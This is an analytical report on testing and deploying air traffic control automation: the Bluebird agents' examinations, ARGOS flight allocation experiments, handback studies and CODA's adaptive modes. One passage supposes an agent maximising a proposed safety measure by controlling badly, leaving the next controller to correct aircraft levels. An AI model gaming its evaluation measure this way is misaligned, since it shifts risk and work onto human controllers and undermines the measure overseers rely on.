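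On Hawk's first attempt, three aircraft missed their agreed exit levels. One was so far above its level that it affected two other sectors, and Hawk did not try to circle it as it descended. Hawk's developers then changed the rules so that it would detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft met its exit level. But Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three examination exercises, so Hawk probably took the same ones twice. Its developers had read detailed reports on its mistakes before the second attempt, so some of the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar traffic.

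Richard Cannon of NATS, interviewed in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, said the agent with the shortened planning horizon failed because it lacked processing power rather than because of its method. If he is right, its ODD should specify the available computing power, because busier traffic takes longer to plan for.

### No losses of separation, but not safe

The assessor found no losses of separation in Falcon's exercises but several situations in which it had not ensured safety. The assessor found that Hawk had also maintained separation throughout, but that it had issued one unsafe clearance, adding headings only afterwards, and had failed to ensure separation six times.

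A hypothetical climb shows how both judgements can be true. Two aircraft are approaching head-on, 35 NM apart. One is 2,000 feet lower and needs to climb above the other. They are closing at 16 NM a minute, so they will be 5 NM apart in about 112 seconds, and by then the lower aircraft must have climbed 3,000 feet.

If its crew respond after 17 seconds and it climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it is 1,000 feet above the other aircraft after 107 seconds, 5 seconds before they come within 5 NM of each other. At 1,500 feet a minute, it would be about 375 feet above the other aircraft at that distance, and they would lose separation. A difference of 500 feet a minute is ordinary, since the twin's predictions of Boeing 737 descents were wrong by more than that on average.

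An agent that issued this clearance in a simulator where the aircraft always climbed at 2,000 feet a minute would never record a loss of separation, but an instructor would fail the agent the first time it did so. The safe clearance is to climb to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and continue climbing once the two have passed each other, which works at either rate.

### Why counting losses is a poor test of the domain

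One problem with counting losses of separation is that they are rare, so a short test with none proves very little. If losses happen at random at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is:

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

The probability of no losses in $T$ hours falls to 5% when the true rate $\lambda$ is about $3/T$ an hour. The three exercises last 1.5 hours in total, so a result with no losses is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of two losses an hour. To support a rate of one per 100,000 hours, the figure the UK regulator used for navigation error on neighbouring routes, an agent would need about 300,000 hours without a loss. The twin would take 250 days to simulate that at 50 times real speed, and the result would apply only to the kinds of traffic in the simulation.

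By contrast, the assessor's summary of Hawk lists seven safety errors, or about one every 13 minutes. Developers can measure and correct errors this frequent after a single examination.

Counting losses is even less useful for deciding where the limits of an ODD should be. Suppose developers test an agent in winds of up to 60 knots and record no losses. They cannot tell whether it could also handle 80 knots or whether one slow pilot response would have caused a loss at 60, because the count stays at zero until the safety margin is gone. If losses do occur, the count does not show whether the limit is too loose or the agent is making poor decisions well within it.

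A better measure would be how long the traffic stays safe without further instructions. Developers could pause an exercise every few seconds, stop the agent from issuing clearances, and simulate what happens next many times, with different winds, climb rates and pilot delays. They could record how soon the first loss of separation occurs in, say, the worst 1% of runs. If that time dropped below the 287 seconds that Diedrich estimates a controller and crew need to resolve one conflict, the agent would be too close to its limit even if nothing had gone wrong. An ODD could end at the wind speed or traffic level where the time first drops below that threshold.

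Project Bluebird already has some of the parts. Pepper and colleagues include "assured-safety indicators" among the twin's automatic measures, alongside a count of losses of separation. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) describes a tool that identifies which aircraft affect one another. The tool uses the twin to predict a range of likely levels for each aircraft from the last instruction it received, extending two standard deviations either side. If two aircraft's ranges stay at least 1,000 feet apart until the aircraft have passed each other, their last clearances will probably keep them separated. However, if the prediction errors are normally distributed, about one flight in twenty would fall outside its range, so a safety case would need wider ranges.

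Instructors would still have a role, because an agent can maximise this measure by controlling badly. For example, it could keep every aircraft at a different level throughout the sector and leave the next controller to correct their exit levels.

### What the examination leaves untested

Machine Basic Training tests agents under ordinary conditions, so a satisfactory grade would show little about how an agent behaves when a storm closes a route, radar data become stale or a crew stop answering. The college also intends every agreed exit level in the exercises to be achievable, so an agent has little opportunity to show that it can recognise a situation it cannot handle.

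An exam can safely omit more when it tests a trainee than when it tests an automated system. An examiner can assume that a trainee who has never practised handling a report of cockpit smoke will at least understand a pilot who makes one. Trainees also have further courses to pass before they control real traffic. An automated system may have no ability outside its tested skills, so it needs separate tests on the parts of the syllabus that the exam omits.

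The examination does not test handback or human override. The instructor watches and grades but never takes over, so the results cannot show whether an agent would give enough warning or leave the traffic in a state that someone else could understand. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) places the project's agents between EASA's Levels 2 and 3, where they choose and carry out actions with some possibility of human override, which matters to the safety of such a system.

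A handover test would not be hard to add, because the twin already lets controllers take over individual aircraft while an agent is running. An exercise could begin normally, with a route closing halfway through. One instructor would grade when the agent asked for help, and another would take over its traffic. Six failures to ensure separation would look much worse in such a test, because the person taking over could have limited time to resolve each one.

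### What later tests add

Procter and colleagues provide some evidence on what a controller would take over from automation. In their November 2026 study, controllers watched Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector and commented aloud. The display marked the aircraft that each agent identified as relevant to a chosen flight, and for Falcon it also showed the planned paths.

The controllers often thought the agents fell short of good controlling. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at 12 knots. At that speed, closing from 10 NM to 5 NM takes 25 minutes, and both aircraft would probably have left the sector by then. Hawk also kept an aircraft on a heading when the controllers saw no reason to stop it resuming its own navigation. That would be a nuisance at handback, because the controller taking over would have to remember to send the aircraft back to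 its route.

Hawk was easier to understand, but it had no longer-term plan to pass on. Falcon could show a complete plan for every flight, which one controller called "a lot to interpret". Repeated mistakes also made the controllers increasingly negative about an agent. The findings are preliminary, and nobody had to take control during the study, so it cannot show which display would work better under time pressure.

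Other agents are further from a full examination. Kent and colleagues plan to put Mallard through the same course. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, 2026) describes agents that learned by trial and error to follow routes, reach assigned levels and keep two aircraft apart. These agents learn to make small adjustments, which the software combines into ordinary clearances.

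The examination excludes radio speech, which *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova et al., 2026) tested separately. Nine language models played the controller in a transcript of a light-aircraft flight over San Francisco Bay. They reproduced the style of controllers' speech better than its operational content. In one run, a model kept acknowledging messages and replied "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and given the pilot the next frequency. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the correct instruction. Low-level flights involve different conversations from en-route control, and newer models may do better. But if an automated system had to use the radio after a data link failure, errors that build up over a conversation would be a serious weakness.

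Project Bluebird has also tried an agent on recorded traffic from a real sector. Karp and Iannotta report in *Aerospace America* that the agent controlled flights between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the sector above. The Alan Turing Institute called the results "promising" but gave no figures. Outside developers can now test their own agents in *BluebirdATC*, an open-source version of the twin, and Project Bluebird is running a competition for them.

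The project planned a live shadow trial for 2026, in which an agent would receive current traffic data and send its clearances only to simulated aircraft. The trial would expose the agent to real weather and to traffic that nobody had designed to be solvable. But the real aircraft would still follow the human controllers' instructions, so once the agent chose a different clearance, the twin would have to simulate how the crew and the surrounding traffic would have responded.

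## Experiments on dividing flights between controllers and automation

Hawk, Falcon and Mallard are meant to control every aircraft in a sector. An automated system could instead control only some flights, or only quiet sectors, and leave the rest to a controller. Its ODD would then largely be a rule about which flights it may accept. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre is developing such a system, ARGOS, and the centre's controllers have taken part in several experiments on how to divide the traffic.

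### Automating tasks or automating flights

Most air traffic automation so far has been function-based, meaning that engineers automate one task at a time for all flights. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) contrasts this with a constraint-based strategy, in which software does the whole job but at first only under restricted conditions, which designers widen as the software matures. In driving, Tesla has followed the function-based strategy by adding driver assistance functions step by step, while Waymo followed the constraint-based one by going straight to taxis that drive themselves within certain urban areas.

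The main objection to the function-based strategy is that it makes the controller and the software work one after the other. If software proposes a clearance, the controller has to check it, which can take as long as finding a solution from scratch. As software takes over more tasks, the controller becomes a supervisor, with the familiar risks of boredom, lost skills and poor awareness of the traffic. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, therefore propose assigning each flight entirely to either the controller or the automation, so that the two can work in parallel.

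They acknowledge that the two sides can never be fully separate, because their aircraft share the same airspace. A conflict between a human-controlled flight and an automated one is called a mixed conflict. If the controller has $h$ flights and the automation has $a$, the share of all pairs that could produce a mixed conflict is:

$$\frac{h \times a}{n(n-1)/2}, \qquad n = h + a$$

In a sector with 30 flights, automating three makes 81 of the 435 pairs mixed, or 19%. Automating 15 makes 225 pairs mixed, or 52%, which is the maximum. Maastricht chose the constraint-based strategy to avoid an awkward middle stage in which people monitor software that makes most of the decisions, but this strategy has its own awkward middle stage when the automation controls about half the traffic.

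### ARGOS

ARGOS (ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System) started as an idea for a system that could control traffic between 01:00 and 03:00, according to EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019). Maastricht handles flights above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and northwestern Germany. Its plan for ARGOS now has three levels, which amount to advisory, hybrid and automated modes. These levels are separate from the SESAR and EASA scales.

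| Level | What ARGOS does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (advisory) | Suggests a plan for every flight and sends approved clearances by data link | Approves or rejects each plan, or asks for another; instructs aircraft without data link |
| 2 (hybrid) | Plans and controls the flights that an algorithm allocates to it | Controls all other flights and can take back any of ARGOS's |
| 3 (automated) | Controls all flights and raises an alert when some are outside its "comfort zone" | Monitors when asked, or takes back the flights in question, which returns the sector to level 2 |

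The automated mode is for light traffic, and EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* gives night traffic as an example. The mode also needs working data link on the ground and on board. Europe has required data link for nearly all flights above 28,500 feet since 2020, so the requirement doesn't cover the lowest 4,000 feet of Maastricht's airspace.

ARGOS follows simple rules of good controlling. It tries to send each aircraft directly to its exit point, let it climb as early as possible and let it descend as late as possible. Its plans must also be free of conflicts, with a margin that increases with how far ahead the conflict check extends. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, gives the required distance as 5 NM now, 6 NM one minute ahead and 8 NM eight minutes ahead. In 2019, the eight-minute figure was 6.5 NM. The extra 3 NM now required at eight minutes covers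 a speed error of about 22 knots. A 30-knot wind error would exceed it, so ARGOS needs to keep checking its plans.

ARGOS also needs to check that crews carry out its clearances. For a change of level, it can use the autopilot setting that the aircraft transmits. For a change of route, Hendrickx plans to use the flight path predicted by the aircraft's computer. This is much harder to obtain, as only about 130 of Maastricht's 5,500 daily flights had the necessary connection in 2024, and the centre expected about 800 in 2026. For the other flights, ARGOS would probably have to wait until the turn was visible on radar.

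### The two-minute rule

If an aircraft loses data link or does not carry out a clearance within two minutes, ARGOS must keep the traffic safe while the controller gets back into the loop. The rule as Diedrich quotes it does not specify how long ARGOS must do this, but Diedrich's figure of 287 seconds for resolving one conflict suggests a minimum. Adding the two minutes before the alarm gives 407 seconds, or almost seven minutes from the original clearance.

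This fits within the eight minutes for which ARGOS requires a margin, with 73 seconds to spare. However, before sending a clearance, ARGOS would have to check that the traffic is safe whether or not the aircraft follows it. The spare 73 seconds would have to cover everything that Diedrich's estimate leaves out, such as understanding the rest of the traffic. That could be difficult in the automated mode, because in the final stage de Rooij describes, the controller is neither monitoring the sector nor responsible for it.

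EUROCONTROL claimed in 2019 that controllers do not need to be in the loop for every aircraft at all times, and that ARGOS could bring them back in if necessary. The first claim is plausible because controllers already pay little attention to flights that are unlikely to cause trouble. However, the centre had not yet demonstrated that ARGOS could hand control back to them.

### ARGOS in 2026

Controllers at Maastricht already use some of the decision support that came out of the project, though they still make the decisions themselves. Since 2020, their clearance menus have marked occupied flight levels in colour. A display introduced in 2024 shows which combinations of heading and level are free of conflicts for the next eight minutes.

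The rest was still in development in 2026. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026), a call for tenders that closed in June, sought a programmer for the ARGOS controller display, preferably with experience of large operational systems and software safety standards. The agency's *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026) announced a contract of up to three years for a prototype programmer, signed in July. Maastricht seems to be preparing parts of ARGOS for operational use while still experimenting with others.

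De Rooij notes that legal constraints also currently rule out automated decisions, because the executive controller is ultimately responsible. Hendrickx expects that with ARGOS, liability will shift from individual controllers towards organisations and manufacturers, and from negligence towards defective products.

### Letting controllers choose

The hybrid mode needs a rule for which flights the automation gets. De Rooij first let controllers decide. Six Maastricht controllers each spent 95 minutes in a simulator with the same 104 flights, with 15 to 30 in the airspace at any time. They could delegate a flight to the automation or take it back whenever they liked.

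The automation could change only an aircraft's level. It resolved conflicts between its own flights, and the controller had to resolve those between an automated flight and one of the controller's own. The simulator showed flights in green if it suggested keeping them and in blue if it suggested delegating them, and each controller saw a different set of suggestions. Some sets were based on how far a flight had to climb or descend, and others on which of two neighbouring sectors it entered first. The simulator suggested that one of the remaining two controllers keep every flight and that the other delegate every flight.

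Most controllers largely ignored the suggestions. They still delegated a lot of traffic, with median shares between 58% and 94% over the session. But their self-rated workload, collected every three minutes, did not correlate significantly with the share of automated flights, probably because they kept much of the work. Controllers had charge of flights for only 23% of the total flight time but issued 51% of the clearances.

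In many cases, a controller took a flight from the automation, sent it directly to a later point on its route and handed it back, because the automation could not issue direct routes. Of the flights that changed hands, 43% spent less than a minute with the controller. In practice, the controllers had gone back to dividing the work by function. An ODD therefore has to do more than list the permitted flights. It also has to require that the automation can issue every kind of clearance those flights are likely to need.

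### Why a geographic split was unpopular

A geographic split, with the automation controlling one sector and the controller the next, would be easy to define. De Rooij reports in the thesis summary that most of the six controllers rejected it, but in the detailed results three rejected it outright, two saw some use for it when one sector was busy, and one did not comment. Those who objected said the choice between controller and automation should depend on the traffic situation, not on the location.

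One controller largely followed a geographic suggestion and delegated 95% of the flight time in the sector marked for automation. This controller found it hard to handle a single manual flight surrounded by automated ones and delegated flights as they crossed the sector border. This difficulty is a reason to keep neighbouring flights all manual or all automated, even if the sector border is the wrong place to divide them.

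The result does not count against the automated mode of ARGOS, even though that mode would give the automation a whole sector. The controllers judged a split of ordinary daytime traffic, in which flights cross between the two sides and may conflict near the border. At 02:00 there would be fewer such flights, and the controller might have no other traffic to handle. None of the experiments tested that case.

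### Telling basic flights from complex ones

Maastricht calls a flight "basic" if it needs little attention or intervention. Overflights, which cross the airspace with little change of level, are the obvious candidates, but there are few of them. In a 25-minute sample of traffic over Belgium and Luxembourg, 12 flights, or 14%, had no planned change of level. Including flights with a change of less than 5,000 feet raised the share to 36%. According to EUROCONTROL, 80% of traffic across Maastricht's whole airspace climbs or descends.

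An overflight can also be complex if it crosses a busy stream at the same level. To find out what makes a single flight complex, de Rooij showed static traffic pictures to 15 controllers, five for each of three sectors. Each sector had 36 pictures. Every picture combined the same real radar snapshot with one added flight, whose position or exit conditions varied. The controllers marked the aircraft that affected the added flight and rated its complexity from 0 to 100.

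On average, the controllers marked 10% of the surrounding aircraft. The more they marked, the higher they tended to rate the complexity, with a correlation of 0.55 on a scale where 1 would mean identical rankings. A machine-learning model predicted fairly well which aircraft they would mark, and it found 89% of those that all five controllers had marked. It relied mostly on how close the two aircraft would come and whether they might be at the same level at some point. This is good evidence that complexity comes mainly from interactions between flights.

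The five controllers agreed much more on which surrounding aircraft were irrelevant than on which mattered. All five made the same choice for about 86% of the aircraft, but nearly all of these were aircraft that nobody marked. The thesis's figures imply that at least one controller marked an aircraft in 408 cases, and that all five marked it in only 89 of these (22%).

The complexity rating itself was harder to predict. A second model explained only about 16% of the variation for controllers whose ratings were not in its training data. De Rooij also asked how comfortable the controllers would be with delegating the added flight, but technical problems destroyed most of the answers. The experiment therefore could not establish a score at which a flight stops being basic.

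ARGOS may not need a precise score. De Rooij concludes that controllers' ratings reliably identify flights at either end of the scale, and suggests leaving undetermined flights with the controller. A controller who handles a few basic flights unnecessarily loses some time, but automation that accepts a complex flight may have to hand it back in the middle of a conflict. This caution limits the reduction in workload, which could be quite small if most of the traffic falls in the middle of the scale.

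### Dividing by flow or by interaction

In the last and most realistic experiment, de Rooij compared two fixed ways of dividing the traffic. Fourteen Maastricht controllers handled the airspace over Belgium and Luxembourg in a 25-minute simulation with 88 flights, based on real traffic from a Saturday in September 2023. Each controller did the exercise twice, once with each division, and half of them did so in the reverse order.

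The flow-based division gave the automation all overflights with a level change of less than 5,000 feet, plus arrivals and departures at Amsterdam. This rule is easy to apply because the assignment of a flight does not depend on any other flight.

The interaction-based division used a fast simulation of every flight's expected path, ignoring conflicts, to find pairs that would trigger a short-term conflict alert. The alert's settings were widened from the usual 5 NM and two minutes to 10 NM and eight minutes. Both flights in each pair were assigned either to controllers or to the automation. Each division gave the automation roughly half the traffic.

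The controllers preferred the interaction-based division. It also slightly improved efficiency, which de Rooij measured by the distance flown. Workload differed significantly only in the last five minutes, when a group of flights from London had to climb by more than 5,000 feet. The flow-based rule therefore gave all of them to the controller, whose share of flights rose to an average of 63%, compared with 46% under the interaction-based division.

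The workload result is weak evidence for the interaction-based division in general. It came from one group of flights and only from the seven controllers who had done the flow-based exercise first, so practice may explain part of it. De Rooij excluded those five minutes from most of the other comparisons.

Rules that consider flights one at a time put no limit on how many the controller ends up with. At the simulation's peak of 35 flights, a 63% share would give the controller 22. That is more than the 20 Maastricht allows a controller in this airspace for sustained periods, though less than the 24 it allows at peak moments. An ODD for a shared sector should therefore limit the controller's traffic as well as the automation's.

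An interaction-based rule could also struggle to divide busy traffic because interactions link flights into chains. If flight A interacts with B, and B with C, all three should go to the same side. In a random network, such chains start to merge into one large group once each flight has more than one link on average. For 30 flights, that takes only slightly more than 15 interacting pairs out of 435. Real traffic is not random, but busy streams could form large groups too. The algorithm would then have to give nearly all the flights to one side or split a group and accept some mixed conflicts.

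### Who resolves a mixed conflict

Controllers find mixed conflicts hard because they may know little about the automated flight. In the free-delegation experiment, controllers said they paid less attention to blue aircraft, though they were still responsible for them. One mixed conflict triggered a short-term alert, surprising the controller, who had not noticed the automated aircraft in "a sea of blue aircraft".

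De Rooij tested an extreme version of this with static pictures. Controllers first dealt with a few flights, and then new ones appeared, representing automated traffic they had never looked at. Controllers took longer to find conflicts when more new flights appeared, but the total number of flights made little difference. Eye tracking showed that they looked longer at pairs containing a new flight. In practice, controllers would usually have seen the automated flights at some point, so the effect should be smaller.

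There are several possible rules for resolving mixed conflicts:

- **The controller resolves them.** This protects the controller's own plan, but it adds work and requires knowledge of the automated flight. Both of the simulations with moving traffic used this rule.
- **The automation proposes a solution.** The controller then has to check it, which brings back the serial work that dividing the flights was meant to avoid.
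- **The automation moves its own flight.** This saves the controller work, but the controller may move the other aircraft at the same time, and the two changes could cancel each other out.
- **An algorithm chooses the flight that needs the smaller change.** Researchers have proposed this for sectorless control, in which a controller stays with a flight across several sectors. With automation, the algorithm would also have to consider which clearances each side can issue.

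Whichever rule applies, the controller has to know it in advance and the automation has to be programmed with it. A deadline would probably help. In the last experiment, the automation marked mixed conflicts eight minutes before a loss of separation, if it had detected them by then, and left the controller to resolve them. Instead, it could move its own flight to a free level if the controller hadn't claimed the conflict by six minutes before the loss of separation. Six minutes is only an illustration, but it leaves some time beyond Diedrich's estimate of 287 seconds. The automation would also have to alert the controller when it acted, and the controller would have to keep the flight's new level free.

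Preventing mixed conflicts is better still. After the last experiment, de Rooij concluded that the automation should be able to issue the same instructions as controllers and apply the same agreements with neighbouring sectors. If the controller expects a flight to descend early under such an agreement but the automation keeps it high for as long as possible, the controller may clear another aircraft into its path.

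### When a simple flight becomes complex

Both divisions in the last experiment were fixed, so a flight kept the same colour from entry to exit and controllers could not take automated flights back. The fast simulation could also work through the whole traffic sample beforehand, which gave the interaction-based division an advantage it would not have in service.

In real traffic, a flight that is basic on entry may not remain basic. Suppose an overflight takes 25 minutes to cross the airspace and has no conflicts within the next eight minutes. The automation accepts it based on the first 64 NM of a 200 NM crossing. Ten minutes later, a storm pushes another stream of traffic towards its route. The flight now interacts with four aircraft under human control, so the original allocation no longer fits, although it was reasonable at the time.

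De Rooij suggests reallocating flights when their complexity changes by more than a certain amount. The free-delegation experiment gives some support for this, because controllers often kept a flight through its climb, descent or conflict and delegated it afterwards. Handing a flight to automation at that point is easier than taking one over, because the controller already knows the flight and the difficult part is over. A flight that becomes complex under automation has to go to a controller who may hardly have looked at it, when a conflict is already developing.

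Timing therefore matters as much as the complexity score. If the conflict is more than eight minutes away, the automation could hand the flight back before it becomes urgent. If the conflict is closer, it may be safer for the automation to separate the aircraft first and reallocate them later. The controller could also delegate the other flight, so that the automation handles both. A single threshold could make flights switch back and forth between the controller and the automation, especially if the score is as uncertain as the one in the rating experiment. With two thresholds, the automation could, for example, accept flights with a score below 40 and keep them until the score rises above 60.

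These experiments did not test such a scheme. All the participants came from one centre, where Tisza, a co-author of the 2024 paper, works. Tisza was also a contact for ARGOS. The simulations had no wind and no radio conversations, every aircraft complied, and the automation never failed. Controllers in the first simulation could cancel a delegation at any time, but none of the experiments had the automation hand back a flight it could no longer handle.

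## Experiments on controllers who must take over

In de Rooij's simulations, the automation never failed. Other researchers have made automation fail without warning to see whether the people monitoring it would notice. In most of these experiments, people noticed less when they had relied more on automation. In a large 2025 experiment, however, participants coped worst when the simplest aid failed.

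### Out of the loop

Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and it starts well before anything fails. The executive controller who cleared IVB995 to climb in stages had first compared it with two other aircraft, and so remembers which aircraft matter and what still has to happen. A controller who watches software issue the same clearances sees the same climb, but may not know that its last step depends on a third aircraft.

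When the automation stops, the controller has to work out which flights might conflict while the traffic keeps moving. With 20 flights on the screen, reading each label for three seconds takes a minute, and the flights form 190 pairs. A controller who has been handling them has already ruled out most of those pairs as possible conflicts, but someone taking over has to do that first, while answering the radio. The workload can therefore jump from very low to higher than normal within a minute.

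For a 1997 FAA report, controllers watched re-creations of real operational errors, in which a controller had let aircraft get too close. Researchers stopped each re-creation at two points, one of them the moment of the error, and asked the controllers about the traffic. Workload was higher at the moment of the error. When workload was high, the controllers appeared to pay less attention to some aircraft so that they could keep track of more important ones.

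Ignoring some aircraft is sensible if the controller knows which ones are safe to ignore. After the automation hands back control, the controller may have to start ignoring some aircraft before finding out which ones those are.

### When monitoring replaces control

In one early experiment, 18 controllers worked in simulated Free Flight, a concept in which crews choose their own routes. In some runs they controlled the aircraft, and in others they only monitored them. They detected conflicts less well in heavy traffic than in moderate traffic, and less well when monitoring than when controlling, even though no equipment had broken.

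Two later experiments gave experienced controllers a software aid for conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they detected a particular conflict better without it. Low workload is therefore poor evidence that a controller is ready to take over, because an aid can reduce workload by removing the checks that would have revealed its mistakes.

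General Aviation News (2009) reports an experiment by Sethumadhavan, who trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. For one group, the software only colour-coded the aircraft's altitudes. When the systems failed, people with more automation were less able to detect collisions.

NASA's simulations point to another problem: the sector may be too busy for anyone to take back. Homola's *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels* compared controllers working manually, controllers using conflict-resolution software from NASA's Advanced Airspace Concept, and the software alone, at the traffic levels of the time and at two and three times those levels. The automation improved safety significantly.

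Tripling Finck's usual load of 10 to 15 aircraft would give 30 to 45, well above the 24 that Maastricht allows a controller at peak moments over Belgium and Luxembourg. Even the most alert controller could not take over a sector with that much traffic. A provider that uses automation to accept more traffic than a person can handle can no longer rely on a controller to take over the whole sector, which is why NASA's concept includes a separate automated backup.

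In another NASA simulation, researchers hid all the traffic until the software predicted a conflict, then showed every aircraft at once. They wanted to study how controllers solve conflicts they had no part in finding. The same method would be a demanding test of handback because the controller starts with no picture of the traffic.

### A single failure for each participant

In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people in a simulation with two kinds of automation. One highlighted conflicts and near misses but left people to resolve the conflicts, while the other resolved conflicts itself. Each participant had one kind or both, and experienced a single failure.

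| Automation provided | What failed | Participants who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution only | Resolution | Comparison group |
| Highlighting and resolution | Resolution only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighting and resolution | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points more |

If the four groups were the same size, each had 48 people, so a difference of 8 percentage points is about four people and a difference of 42 points is about twenty. The 8-point difference could easily be smaller in another sample, but the 42-point difference is much too large to attribute to chance.

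People who still had working highlights also detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than the comparison group. Two cruising aircraft flying towards each other get about 6 NM closer in that time, which is more than the separation minimum. Diedrich's estimate of 287 seconds for resolving a conflict allows only 3 seconds for noticing the problem, because it assumes an alarm sounds. Noticing could take much longer if the automation fails without an alarm.

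Surprisingly, the simplest aid did the most harm when it failed. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants relied too heavily on the highlights to decide where to look. Sethumadhavan, by contrast, found that detection was poorer with more automation. The results may differ because of what each aid replaces: people using colour-coded altitudes must still search for conflicts, but they may stop searching when conflicts are highlighted. If so, the level of automation is a poor guide to how well someone will take over, and designers should ask whether the person still has a reason to look at every aircraft.

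The results also bear on ODD monitors, because a monitor that highlights trouble directs the controller's attention much as the highlighting did in the experiment. Such a monitor should help if it works while the main automation fails, but if it misses an exit from the ODD, the controller may be less likely to notice the exit than with no monitor. A monitor that uses the same radar feed as the automation could fail at the same time (the third row of the table), which is a good reason to give the conflict alert its own data and software.

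### Rare failures are hard to study

In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026), people controlled a simulated en-route sector for 24 minutes, spending eight minutes each with high automation, today's tools, and high automation that malfunctioned. The sector held more than 15 aircraft on average, with up to three conflicts to solve at once.

A malfunction every 24 minutes in a simulator is 2,500 times as frequent as it would be in a system that failed once every 1,000 hours in service. Participants also know that researchers have probably planned a problem, so they may watch more closely than a controller who has seen nothing go wrong for months. The detection times measured for silent failures are therefore probably shorter than they would be in service.

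Giving each person only one failure reduces this problem but yields one measurement per person, so researchers need large samples, and licensed controllers are scarce. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), for example, recruited 204 undergraduates with an average age of 21. They received course credit or 40 Australian dollars, plus a performance bonus of 5 to 20 dollars. Half worked with lower-degree automation and half with higher-degree automation.

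Students lack a controller's training, so a provider cannot use their response times to determine how long a handback should take. Comparisons between groups of students are more useful, because the same limits on attention probably affect controllers too. But professional habits could change the results of even those comparisons. For example, a controller who regularly scans the whole screen might depend less on highlighted conflicts than a student does.

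The experiments could overstate the difficulty of taking over, because they often use busy traffic. ARGOS would first run by itself at quiet times, when there might be only a few aircraft and no conflicts for several minutes. A controller could understand such a sector quickly. But the controller might have had almost nothing to do since midnight, and a 24-minute test in the daytime cannot reproduce that.

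### Automation that responds to the controller

Adaptive automation is meant to prevent the problem by changing the amount of help as the work changes. CODA, the planned assistant in the earlier storm scenarios, combines traffic forecasts with measurements of the controller. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for changing CODA's level of automation.

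The assistant has three modes. In manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it proposes to take over tasks and waits for the controller to approve. In the third, it starts taking over tasks by itself, tells the controller, and allows a short time for a veto.

Three things can trigger a change of mode: traffic, task load and the controller's mental state. The last comes from signals such as brain activity (EEG), heart rate and eye movements. For each trigger, software rates the present situation and the predicted one as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), and takes a weighted average. The highest of the three averages then determines how much help the controller seems to need:

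$$S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p, \qquad S = \max(S_T, S_L, S_M)$$

Here $X_c$ is the present rating, $X_p$ is the predicted one, and the two weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal, traffic is medium now and the forecast is high, so the traffic score is 2.5. If task load scores 1.5 and mental state 1, the overall score is 2.5, and the assistant would offer more help before traffic peaks. Separate thresholds for moving up and down, with minimum waiting times, stop the assistant from switching back and forth.

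In this design, the assistant handles only support tasks, such as preparing a change of transponder code or a standard arrival route. The controller remains responsible for separation and for every flight in a suspected conflict. Veyrié and colleagues also bar the third mode whenever the estimate of mental state is missing or unreliable.

### Tired and overloaded controllers need different help

CODA gives controllers more automation as their spare mental capacity falls. The system in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) instead reduced automation when brain signals showed that a controller's vigilance had fallen, so that the controller had more to do.

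At the lower level, controllers had to accept flights by hand and resolve conflicts themselves. The display also highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 NM since the controller last looked at it, which takes about 11 seconds at cruising speed. This re-engages controllers more gently than a sudden failure does, because the system is still working and can return the tasks gradually.

Both rules make sense, but one suits an overloaded controller, who needs less work, and the other suits a bored controller, who may need more. CODA's index combines workload, stress, fatigue, vigilance and drowsiness into a single rating, so two controllers with the same score could need opposite treatment.

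The printed formula makes this worse because it takes the highest of the three scores. A drowsy controller in a nearly empty sector could therefore reach the most automated mode on mental state alone, and would then have even less to do. Veyrié and colleagues say that a poor mental state should support more automation only when traffic or task load is also high, and changing the formula to require this would be easy.

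If a sensor slips and the estimate becomes unreliable, CODA's assistant drops to a lower mode, even at a traffic peak. This returns only support tasks to the controller, but in a system that controlled flights, the same rule would hand aircraft back to a busy controller because of a faulty sensor. It would be safer for such a system to keep the flights already delegated to it, accept no more, and wait for the peak to pass.

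### What CODA's simulation found

*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes how four controllers tested CODA in Madrid in March 2025. They worked with realistic displays and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell steadily in another, and had two sudden peaks in the third.

The prototype allocated whole flights, a bigger step than delegating support tasks. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the higher level, the system assigned selected flights to a digital assistant, and the controller could take them back. Yellow circles marked the assistant's flights on the screen.

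Bonelli reports better vigilance and awareness of the traffic, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts at peak times. Mental workload did not change significantly, partly because controllers were still learning the system and partly because they had to monitor the flights they had delegated. De Rooij divided the traffic between controller and automation because of this monitoring problem, which remained in CODA. The CODA project's announcement lists workload among the improvements, possibly because it also covers an earlier small simulation.

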